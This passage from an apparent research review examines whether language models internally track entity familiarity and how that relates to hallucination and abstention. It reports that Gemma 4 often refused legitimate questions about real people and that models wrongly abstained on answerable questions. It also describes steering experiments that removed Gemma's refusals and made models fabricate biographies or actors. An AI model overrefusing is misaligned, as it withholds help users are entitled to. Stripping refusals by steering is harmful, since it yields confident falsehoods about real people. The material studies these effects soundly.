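Brzezinka's audit of 2,520 answers found only two refusals, both from the largest Bielik model, one about an obscure athlete and the other about a fabricated one. Brzezinka told the models to answer in one sentence, which may partly explain why refusals were so rare. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 12B often declined when given the same prompt. It refused all five times for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the fabricated ones. Brzezinka did not test whether Bielik would decline more often if invited to.

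In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) compared four model families using a new set of Polish people and cities. He sampled five answers about each of 80 fabricated entities and 240 real ones, with the real ones spread evenly from least to most popular. He also trained a probe on each model's activity at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

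| Model | Probe's AUROC, real against fabricated | Refusals, real entities | Refusals, fabricated entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |

The strength of the signal doesn't explain which model declines. Bielik and PLLuM had a slightly stronger signal than Gemma but never used it to decline, as the third view predicts. Declining would have been reasonable, since by a strict standard PLLuM gave mostly correct answers about only 25 of the 240 real entities, and Qwen3 about only 7.

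A rule outside the model could act on the signal instead. Brzezinka simulated a system that answers only about the entities the probe rates most familiar. Compared with answering everything, this reduced the error rate, averaged over every possible cutoff, from 84% to 70% for Bielik, from 92% to 85% for PLLuM, and from 98% to 92% for Qwen3. Most answers were still wrong because these models know so little about the entities in the test.

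Gemma's refusals depended heavily on the type of entity. It declined 52% of the time for real musicians, 58% for athletes and 64% for writers, but only 3% for cities. Better knowledge of cities can't explain this. Gemma answered questions about 149 real entities, which must include nearly all of the 60 cities, but its answers were mostly correct for only 13 of the 149, so it got most of the cities wrong. Brzezinka suggests that Gemma has a policy of caution about biographies in addition to its knowledge signal. Such a policy would make sense, since false claims about people can harm them, but refusal counts alone can't show that Google trained the model to have it.

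### Steering refusals in Gemma 4

Brzezinka then tested whether changing the familiarity signal would change Gemma's refusals. To get a direction from unfamiliar to familiar, he took the average vector for the famous athletes at layer 30 of 48 and subtracted the average for the obscure and fabricated ones. He added or subtracted this direction at every position while the model answered, varying the strength, α. At α = 24, the added vector was about 39% as long as the vector it changed, which is far weaker than the steering Ferrando and colleagues used.

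The table shows how often Gemma declined.

| Athletes | No steering | Towards familiar (α = 8) | Towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | Not reported |
| Fabricated | 64% | 0% | Not reported |

When steered towards unfamiliar, Gemma declined to describe any of the famous athletes, including Robert Lewandowski. Steering the other way cut refusals for the obscure and fabricated athletes from 73% overall to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies for them. The results were nearly the same when Brzezinka sampled five answers at random instead of always taking the most likely next token.

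For comparison, he steered with random directions of the same length. These never produced a refusal, but they often reduced the output to repetition or nonsense, and always did so at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect. So not every large disturbance makes Gemma decline, but meaningful directions other than familiarity might. A stricter control would use directions for other properties, such as the athlete's sport, that also leave the output fluent.

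#### A separate refusal direction in the late layers

Before steering, Brzezinka checked whether the familiarity signal predicted which athletes Gemma would decline to describe. The signal predicted refusals well for the famous athletes (AUROC 0.955) but poorly for the obscure and fabricated ones (about 0.6). Activity in the late layers predicted refusals in those groups much better (0.96 to 0.98).

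He therefore computed another direction at layer 44, the average vector for the unfamiliar athletes that Gemma declined to describe minus the average for those it described. It is nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction (a cosine similarity of −0.14), so the familiarity direction isn't simply the refusal direction. Subtracting the layer-44 direction cut refusals for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Adding it raised them by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and it had no effect on refusals for famous athletes, although these had plenty of room to rise. The layer-44 direction may carry a decision already made in earlier layers, which would explain why subtracting it prevents many refusals while adding it causes few.

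The familiarity direction hardly predicted Gemma's refusals among the unfamiliar athletes, so Brzezinka expected steering along it to have no effect on them, but it did. A signal can therefore influence a decision even where it fails to predict it. The prediction may fail because the signal varies too little within the group.

#### Why the experiment doesn't reveal the ordinary route

The experiment shows that steering along this direction changes whether Gemma refuses, but it doesn't establish that Gemma's refusals depend on the direction when there is no steering. Brzezinka steered at every position, including the words of the answer, whereas the natural signal he measured is at the end of the question. The direction may also represent more than familiarity, because he computed it by comparing famous athletes with a mixture of obscure and fabricated ones. The two groups differ in popularity,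 in whether the athletes exist, and possibly in the form of their names.

He also tested the steering on the same athletes he had used to compute the direction. A direction computed from some of the athletes separated the others equally well (AUROC 0.80), but he did not repeat the steering on held-out athletes.

A more direct test would change the signal only within its normal range and only where the model normally produces it, then check whether refusals follow. Che and Li ran a similar test on older models, with mixed results. Gemma 4's treatment of cities also suggests that its refusals depend on more than familiarity.

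### Whether the push to abstain comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, some were about a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required a document the researchers had removed.

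The researchers examined the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities, using those from before it began its response. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. In one of their examples, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the most likely first token of an answer was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the most likely first token of an abstention.

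The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. To find which components produced the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all of them open or all of them shut. The components that mattered were those whose gates did not follow this push, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promoted abstention tended to act in later layers than those that promoted answering, and were often too weak to reverse the earlier components' effect.

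Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the contributions of these components. It was 81% accurate at judging whether a question was answerable, 12 percentage points better than the margin. It also reduced abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contain information about answerability that their decisions don't fully use, which supports the third view.

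The idea that models answer too readily fits the results less well. The models wrongly declined answerable questions about as often as they wrongly answered unanswerable ones. When the researchers moderately amplified the components that promote abstention, wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell by about a third, but wrongful abstentions on answerable ones rose from 32% to 42%. Reducing both errors requires models to distinguish the two kinds of question better, which a general push towards caution won't achieve.

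These questions also involve a different kind of ignorance. A model can read a passage and find that the answer isn't there, but it has no passage to check when the question is whether its parameters contain the name of Obama's dentist or the birthplace of Brenda Johnston. Both questions have answers, and the researchers say their study doesn't cover wrong answers to such questions.

### Abstention directions and reported confidence

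Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that control abstention when a question is ambiguous, when the model lacks knowledge and when a request is harmful. For lack of knowledge, they used pairs of questions that differ in only one name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. They subtracted the average vector for the real names from the average for the invented ones.

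In some of the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding this direction made the model decline more questions about invented things, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions had no clear effect. The three directions overlapped only slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19 at the layers where they worked best, but steering with one could affect the other kinds of abstention. For example, the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model wrote in its reasoning that it recalled no such character. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model named an invented actress, Emily Lacey.

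This shows that researchers can adjust the step between a model's internal state and its response, as the third view requires. But adding the direction also made the model decline more questions about real things, so the steering made it more cautious without clearly making it better at choosing when to decline. The lack-of-knowledge questions were all about invented entities, so the direction may represent an unfamiliar name, and the study provides no evidence on missing facts about familiar entities.

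Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to state their chance of success, from 0 to 1, before and after attempting each of 100 problems. In most of the models, higher stated confidence generally went with higher accuracy. But the models did not consistently reason for longer when their stated confidence was low, and several reasoned for longer when it was high.

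The researchers then built a harness, a program that controls how a model works through a problem. The harness used the two ratings to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try again, and a separate call to the model chose among the attempts. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% across 1,859 problems in science, coding and visual reasoning, and from 16% to 42% on the problems where the model had low confidence in its first answer.

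It is less clear how much of this improvement came from acting on confidence. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the harness scored 47.0%, while retrying at random with the same average number of retries scored 45.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the only one of the nine models whose confidence ratings passed all the researchers' checks for matching its accuracy and ranking right answers above wrong ones.

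The study supports a general version of the third view, in which models report useful confidence but don't use it to decide how much effort to spend. It provides little evidence about ignorance of facts, because the harness responds to low confidence by trying again. That succeeds when the model can solve the problem, but it can't supply a dentist's name that the model never learned.

### What a policy can do about missing facts

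A policy for when to answer can use only information the model has. The clearest evidence for the third view concerns unfamiliar entities, where models plainly have that information. The evidence is much weaker for familiar entities. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline, but this did not help them separate associated hallucinations from correct answers, and Brzezinka found no reliable sign of which famous athletes a model would describe incorrectly.

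Cheang and colleagues' figures for the most popular people give a rough idea of what a better policy could achieve. Llama-3-8B got 52% of these questions right, while 14% led to associated hallucinations and 34% to unassociated ones. Suppose the model could use only a person's familiarity to decide whether to answer. If all these people were equally familiar, it would have to treat every question the same way. With a penalty of 3 points for each error, answering them all would earn 0.52 − 3 × 0.48 = −0.92 points per question, so the best policy would be to decline them all, including the 52% it would have got right.

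Now suppose the model could also detect every unassociated hallucination in advance and decline those questions. Of the answers it still gave, 79% would be right, and the average score would rise to 0.52 − 3 × 0.14 = 0.10. Real detectors are less accurate, but the example shows that better incentives would help with familiar people only if the model's internal state reflected something about the particular fact as well as the person.

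A model could also learn which kinds of fact it usually lacks. Gemma treats people and cities differently, which suggests that a policy can depend on the category of a question. Training might therefore teach a model to decline questions about dentists' names, however famous the patient. The model would then correctly decline the question about Obama's dentist without having detected that this particular name was missing. The same rule would not stop a model from answering "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born, because models usually know presidents' birthplaces.

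## Whether the signal tracks familiarity or the form of a name

All three views assume that a model's activity differs between famous and invented names because the famous ones appeared in its training data. The difference could instead come from the form of the names. Invented names may have odd spellings, unusual lengths or rare word pieces, and a probe can learn to detect any of these. It could then distinguish the footballer Robert Lewandowski from the fabricated Roman Lewandowicz even if the model had stored nothing about either.

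The form of a name can reveal a lot about whether the entity is real. Galeone and colleagues separated real entities from fake ones such as "Norlandia" with 83% accuracy, using only the length of the vector that the model assigns to a name's token before the first layer. That vector is the same wherever the token appears, so it can't depend on the model recalling anything. To limit the influence of a name's form, Brzezinka measured activity at the end of the question instead of the end of the name. The groups were somewhat easier to separate at the end of the name, but an odd string of letters has its most direct effect there.

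### Famous and obscure real names

The simplest control is to leave out the invented names and compare famous athletes with obscure real ones. The table shows how well Brzezinka's measures of spread separated famous athletes from obscure ones, and obscure athletes from invented ones, in the four Bielik models. For comparison, it also gives the AUROC from counting the tokens in each name.

| Model size (parameters) | Famous against obscure: spread | Famous against obscure: token count | Obscure against fabricated: spread | Obscure against fabricated: token count |
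|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The scores for separating famous from obscure athletes, 0.97 to 1.00, are as high as those for separating famous from fabricated ones. The famous and obscure athletes are all real people with ordinary Polish names, so neither odd invented names nor whether a person exists can explain the result. Galeone and colleagues found a similar result in Gemma 2 2B, where a single attention head separated common from obscure real entities with an AUROC of 0.993.

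Length could explain the separation between famous and obscure names in the two smaller models, where famous names average 3.2 tokens and obscure ones 4.0. Fame partly causes this difference, because tokenizers tend to give frequent strings their own tokens. The names of some major Polish cities are a single token, which no invented name could be. But the two larger models use a different tokenizer, under which token count barely predicts fame, and the measures of spread still separated the groups almost perfectly. The test can't exclude every difference in form, because famous athletes might have more common surnames.

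### Obscure and fabricated names

The AUROC for separating the obscure athletes from the fabricated ones was 0.70 to 0.82 for the measures of spread and 0.82 to 0.91 for the probe. It should have been close to 0.5 if the signal reflected only familiarity and the models knew as little about the obscure athletes as about the fabricated ones.

Some of this comes from choosing the best of many layers, which occasionally gave scores above 0.71 even when Brzezinka shuffled the labels. By that standard, the smallest model's 0.70 could be due to chance, and the next model's 0.74 is only slightly better. The two larger models' scores, and all the probe's scores, are too high to dismiss as chance.

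The remainder could come from the form of the names. The number of tokens also separated obscure from fabricated names a little (0.64) in the two larger models, which have the larger remainder. But it could also come from weak familiarity. A lower-league footballer may appear on a handful of web pages, and a larger model is more likely to have retained something from them. The training text may also have included other people with the same surname. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need real names that are certainly absent from the training text. Songs released after training nearly meet this requirement, and Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity latents fired on most of them, although the titles were real.

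Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much the form of the names helps separate famous from fabricated athletes. This holds only if the fabricated names resemble the famous ones at least as closely as they resemble the obscure ones. In the smaller models they don't, since token count separates famous from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.68, but obscure from fabricated names with an AUROC of only 0.52. The range is therefore better read as a rough guide than as a limit.

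Whatever causes the residue, the signal is a poor way to tell an obscure person from one who doesn't exist. This weakness hardly matters if the system's next step is a web search, which makes sense in both cases, but it does matter if the model's answer to the user will be that no such player exists.

### How much the letters reveal

In his second study, Brzezinka measured the contribution of form by training classifiers that saw only the name as a string of characters, without any language model. The best of them used short runs of letters and separated real from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.79. Length and the number of tokens never exceeded 0.61. His probes on internal activity scored between 0.86 and 0.93. Internal activity therefore contains information that simple letter patterns don't, but letter patterns alone achieve much of the same separation.

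It's less clear that the extra information is familiarity. The letter classifier learned from at most 1,440 names, whereas a language model has processed an enormous amount of text and may have learned much more about what Polish names look like. Brzezinka matched the fabricated names to the real ones for number of tokens but not for how common their parts are, and he acknowledges that a shortcut of this kind remains possible. The measures of spread, which had done well on famous athletes, scored only 0.66 to 0.75 here, below the letter classifier. This comparison was harder because the real names ranged from celebrities to people and places that almost nobody looks up.

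Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, checked their invented names against the training text. They used the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text. For each real subject, they had another language model write substitute names of a similar background, such as Australian-sounding names to replace the cyclist Allan Peiper. They then counted how often a sample of the real and invented names appeared in the Pile. Across eight types of fact, the median count ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and was at most 2 for invented ones.

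Probes at the last token of the name separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters, and less well in smaller ones. They did worst on people and their places of birth or death, where the invented names appeared most often in the Pile. This would be expected if the signal tracked exposure, because some of the "invented" names were not new to the model. It would also be expected if the signal tracked the form of the name, since an invented name that already belongs to somebody is bound to look realistic. A language model may also give its invented names a recognisable style, which a probe at the end of the name could detect.

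### Ten bands of popularity

An invented name might be recognizable from its spelling, but spelling should be a much weaker guide to how famous a real name is. Brzezinka therefore collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and sorted each type into ten equal bands by a year's visits to their Polish Wikipedia pages. He then added 240 invented names.

He tested 12 models from four families: two specialised in Polish (Bielik and PLLuM) and two that are not (Gemma 4 and Qwen3). PLLuM includes Llama and Mistral models further trained on Polish text. He trained a probe in each model to separate the three most popular bands from the fabricated names, then correlated its scores with page views among the real entities only. The table shows the largest model in each family.

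| Model | Specialised in Polish | Probe's AUROC, real against fabricated | Probe's correlation with popularity | Correct answers about the most popular band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | Yes | 0.93 | 0.57 | 68% |
| PLLuM 12B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.28 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 0.87 | 0.09 | 25% of those it attempted |
| Qwen3 14B | No | 0.86 | 0.11 | 16% |

Among the 12 models, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in the Polish-adapted ones and never above 0.11 in the others. Size doesn't explain the difference. The smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 0.35, while Qwen3 rose only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion. Bielik 11B's accuracy also rose with popularity, from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular.

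Brzezinka acknowledges that training a probe on the most popular bands could produce some of this correlation. But he trained the Gemma and Qwen probes in the same way and found almost no correlation. A more serious limitation is that models within a family share much of their training, so the comparison has closer to four independent cases than 12. The results for the measures of spread were also less clear. In the smallest PLLuM model, these measures had no correlation with popularity, while the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.29.

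#### Detecting real names without ranking them

The probes for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 separate real names from invented ones well, but they give a celebrity about the same score as someone whose page is rarely visited. A classifier based only on spelling could produce the same pattern. If certain endings were too common among the invented names, it would reject those names and score all the real ones alike. So for these models, an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87 on real versus invented names is not good evidence of familiarity on its own.

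The signal may still track familiarity. Every real entity in the set has a Polish Wikipedia article, so each name may have appeared in the models' training data at least once, and the signal may reflect only that. Polish page views may also be a poor measure of how often the names appeared in the two model families' training data. In Qwen3, the probe's score helped predict which entities the model would describe wrongly, even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the type of entity. A score based purely on spelling would be unlikely to do that. However, Qwen3 gave mostly correct answers about only seven of the 240 entities in this test, so the result depends on very few successes.

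Gemma's results in the earlier study suggest that the choice of training examples matters. Probes in that study separated famous from obscure real names with an average AUROC of 0.94 in both Gemma models, so Gemma's activity does contain information about fame. The most likely explanation is that a probe uses whichever difference best separates the groups it is trained on. With real and fabricated names, that difference may be the form of the name in one model and familiarity in another. Training on famous and obscure real names would produce a better detector of familiarity.

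### Keeping the names and changing the training

Another way to control for form is to keep the names the same and change what the model has learned. The PLLuM models allow this comparison because researchers can also test the models PLLuM was built from. Further training on Polish raised the probe's correlation with popularity from 0.10 to 0.28 in the model based on Mistral NeMo 12B, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the one based on Llama 3.1 8B. The spelling and tokenization of the names stayed the same.

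The form of a name could explain these increases only if popular entities had more typical names than obscure ones and the extra training made the model more sensitive to that difference. More exposure to the entities themselves is a simpler explanation. The PLLuM models that Brzezinka tested had also been trained to follow instructions, so the additional Polish text may not be the only relevant change.

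Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, applied a similar control by testing models at several points during training. They studied about two dozen types of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each type, they looked for a single linear formula, **o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**, that turns the subject's vector **s** into the vector **o** from which the model predicts the answer. They tested each formula by using it to edit a subject's vector, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

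The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers had appeared together in training, and at 0.66 with how often the subjects had appeared at all. In a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, the edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. This held whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

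The researchers also used the quality of the formulas to estimate how often an answer had appeared in the training text, and were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Estimates based on the model's probabilities and accuracy were barely better than guessing the average. Some of the formula-based estimates were still far off. The estimate for Princess Diana was 5,826 appearances when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, but the true number was 27,094.

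Exposure thus changes a model's representations in a way that spelling can't explain. But Merullo and colleagues did not find a single direction for familiarity. They measured whole types of fact, and the closer link with joint appearances suggests that how often the fact appeared in training matters, not just how often the name did.

#### Frequency of names and frequency of things

Models can also use information about frequency in their answers. Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. The rankings correlated at 0.74 and 0.80 with the number of mentions in the models' training text. Among the 1,000 rarest entities the correlations fell to about 0.3, still higher than the 0.10 for Wikipedia page views. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that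 models go through a phase of training in which they compare entities, for instance countries by area, according to how often each appears in text. Controlled experiments traced this phase to the fact that a few names are very common and most are rare.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a direction that encodes how common each token is in general, which is different from how often a particular person appears in the training data. An entity and its name can also differ in frequency. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the two separately, using 4,284 combinations of a fact and a name for its subject. Such counts would allow a sharper test of what the familiarity signal tracks. If the signal is weak for a rare alias of a well-known video game, such as "BFP4F" for *Battlefield Play4Free*, it tracks the name rather than the game.

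### Changing the language of the question

A signal measured at the end of a question could also depend on the question's wording. To test this, Brzezinka trained probes on activity from Polish questions ("Kim jest...?") and tested them on English ones ("Who is...?"), and vice versa, with the same Polish names in both. He used the famous, obscure and fabricated names from his first study, with four Bielik and two Gemma 4 models. The probes kept 96–101% of their AUROC when distinguishing famous from fabricated names, and 92–100% when distinguishing famous from obscure ones.

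In that test, the probes had been trained on the same names in the other language, so they could have succeeded partly by learning individual names. When he tested them on names that were not in the training data, the Bielik probes kept 98–100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma probes kept only 74–93%. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 rather than zero. A probe that started at 0.90 would score 0.67 if it kept 74%, and it would still keep 56% if it did no better than guessing.

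English questions didn't strengthen the signal in Gemma either, so its weaker results are probably due to how little it knows about these Polish entities, not to trouble with Polish questions. But the experiment can't settle whether the signal tracks familiarity or the form of a name. The names are identical in both languages, so a probe that detected only their spelling would transfer just as well.

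### Existence or exposure

Comparing real names with invented ones also leaves it unclear whether a signal tracks that a thing exists or that its name appeared in the training text, because the real names are the ones that appeared there. Fictional names can separate these possibilities. Neither Bikini Bottom nor the invented city of Norminsk exists, but only Bikini Bottom is likely to appear in training text.

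Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference inside 16 models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, the first version of their study of fictional and invented statements. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many statements it classified differently. The classification changed for up to 40% of statements, compared with at most 8.2% when they relabelled the fictional statements instead.

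Spelling could have caused some of that gap. The invented names had nearly the same distribution of letter pairs as the real ones, but the fictional names did not. When Dies and colleagues revised the study in 2026, they added a second set of invented names with letter pairs like those of the fictional names. The effects inside the models were small in the revised study. In every condition, the median share of true statements that the retrained probe no longer accepted was below 8%, and invented statements did not always have the larger effect.

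The effect on the models' answers was much stronger. For each kind of background in the prompt, the table shows the median share of previously accepted true statements that models stopped accepting.

| Background statements | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, spelled like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names, spelled like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Known fiction | 27% | 34% |

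For cities, the spelling of the invented names made almost no difference. It mattered more for word definitions, but invented names of either kind still disrupted the answers more than names from known fiction did. Prior exposure to a name therefore affects how models respond even when everything in the background is made up. This may be because a model trained on text about Bikini Bottom has also learned that it is fictional, and can keep it separate from real geography.

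Models also have some information about whether things exist. When Sutradhar and Roger asked about Hogwarts and the invented mineral orrenite, the answer for both was "fictional". But a model can judge a plausible name to be real even if it has never seen it before. Before their main tests, Nutter and colleagues removed five entities that the unmodified model had misjudged. Four were made-up names that the model had rated more likely real than not, although web searches had found no matches. The large gap they reported between real and made-up entities therefore excludes the model's clearest mistakes.

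A direct test would be to train a probe only on famous and obscure real people, then apply it to fictional characters. If the probe detects the model's exposure to a name, it should score Sherlock Holmes far above a minor character from a little-known novel.

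## Whether missing facts about familiar entities can be detected inside the model

A model can fail on a question about a familiar person in three ways. It may never have stored the fact, which is presumably why it can't name Barack Obama's first dentist. It may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it for some wordings of the question. Or a stronger association may displace the right answer, as when a model names Chicago as Obama's birthplace. This third case is also a retrieval failure, but it produces a confident wrong answer rather than no answer.

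Strictly, a fact is missing only if the model never stored it. But most of the relevant evidence comes from probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly, without distinguishing missing facts from other causes of error. Like Ferrando and colleagues' latents, such a probe can do well by detecting only how familiar the subject is. Its success is evidence about particular facts only if the subject's familiarity can't explain it.

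### Early attempts to separate the failures

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to find the step of recall at which errors begin. They tested three models on about 80,000 fill-in prompts. For each error, they checked whether the right answer had already appeared at the end of the subject's name, before the model processed the part of the prompt that specifies which fact is needed. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to activity from a middle layer to get a score for every possible next token.

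If the right answer ranked among the top 1% of tokens in at least one layer, they classed the error as a failure of answer extraction. They took this to mean that the model had gathered the answer along with other information about the subject but hadn't selected it. They classed the remaining errors as failures of knowledge enrichment, the early step that gathers this information.

| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
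|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts completed correctly | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors from knowledge enrichment | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Errors from answer extraction | 78% | 70% | 33% |

When the researchers added random noise to the subject's name, the model came to prefer the right answer 55% of the time for extraction errors, compared with 14% for enrichment errors. Uncertainty didn't clearly separate the two. The researchers write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the average entropies they report are slightly lower for those errors (4.54 against 4.76).

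An extraction error doesn't show that the model had stored the fact. The top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and the name of a French politician could easily bring "Paris" into that group even if the model had never learned where he was born. Extraction errors may therefore include many cases where the model knows of a person but never learned the fact in question.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, avoided this problem by studying facts that the model could recall correctly in at least one wording. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat for the same fact in several wordings and kept the facts it got right in one and wrong in another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied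 that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

The researchers used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank across the layers. At its best layer, the correct answer ranked first in 78% of the successful cases but only 31% of the failures. In most failures it never surfaced, but in some it did before later layers suppressed it.

They also trained a classifier on how the probability of the model's chosen word changed from layer to layer, and it distinguished right from wrong outputs with 88% accuracy. Popularity can't easily explain this, because the right and wrong outputs were about the same facts, and errors had little relation to the subject's page views. But only about half of a sample of errors named a wrong entity, while the rest were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty, so the classifier may partly have detected replies that begin with words like "not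 clear". Since the model had stored every fact in the study, the results also don't show whether a missing fact looks different from one that the model can't retrieve.

### How often the fact is stored after all

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models fail to recall facts they have stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, two questions might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other two might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

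By this measure, the strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. The same models could not recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. In the strongest models, popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall. Popularity therefore seems to affect recall more than storage in these models.

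Some of the gap comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of the two storage tests, but as known only if it passed all four recall tests. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would appear to have stored 96% of the facts and to know 41% of them. Real results on the same fact aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller, but it still favours the researchers' conclusion. The passage may also help a model guess an answer it never stored.

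The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training text, so the study can't show how often models lack details that few documents mention. It does suggest that when a large model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it has usually stored the fact but failed to recall it. A probe trained to predict such errors would therefore mostly learn to detect failed recall.

### Estimating knowledge from the name

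In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained probes to predict how many questions about an entity a model would answer correctly. They gave the model a sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon" and trained the probes on the vectors at the end of the name, taken about three-quarters of the way through the layers. Their data covered 3,472 entities, with about five questions on each.

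The probes' predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. Wikipedia page views, the researchers' measure of popularity, correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32. This comparison is unfair to popularity, because a few celebrities with enormous numbers of views can dominate a correlation. The researchers also tried a logarithmic scale, which reduces this problem, and report that the probes still did better in every case. But for the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B, the probe did barely better than popularity (0.66 versus 0.65). The probes' remaining advantage may also come partly from measuring exposure better than page views do.

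To change what a model knew, the researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities. The share of questions about the entity that it answered correctly rose by 0.16 on average, and the probe's score rose by 0.18. The spelling of the names stayed the same, so it can't explain these increases. But the paragraphs gave the model both new facts and more exposure to the name, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

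The fine-tuning also made the model less accurate on questions about other entities, while the probe's scores for those entities hardly changed. The researchers examined 85 entities for which accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. They took the vectors for the name from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the model, which bypassed most of the later layers. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still had the information but couldn't retrieve it, and the probe's score reflected what the model had stored.

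As Gottesman and Geva acknowledge, such a probe can't identify a particular missing fact. A score of 55% for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. Like the activation of the known-entity latent, the score is the same for every question about him.

### Predicting accuracy from the whole question

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's activations at the last token of the question, where the activations could depend on the particular fact. For each model, they subtracted the average activation vector for trivia questions it answered wrongly from the average for those it answered correctly. They then scored new questions by how far their vectors lay along the direction of this difference.

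For comparison, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the questions, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the text. These classifiers had no access to the tested model's internal activity. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models for both methods when trained only on the trivia questions.

| Test questions | Internal direction | Text of the question |
|---|---|---|
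| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| A notable person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On general trivia, the text of the question was a better predictor than the internal direction in five of the six models. The internal direction transferred better to cities and people, but neither method was much use on the mathematics problems, which require several steps of reasoning.

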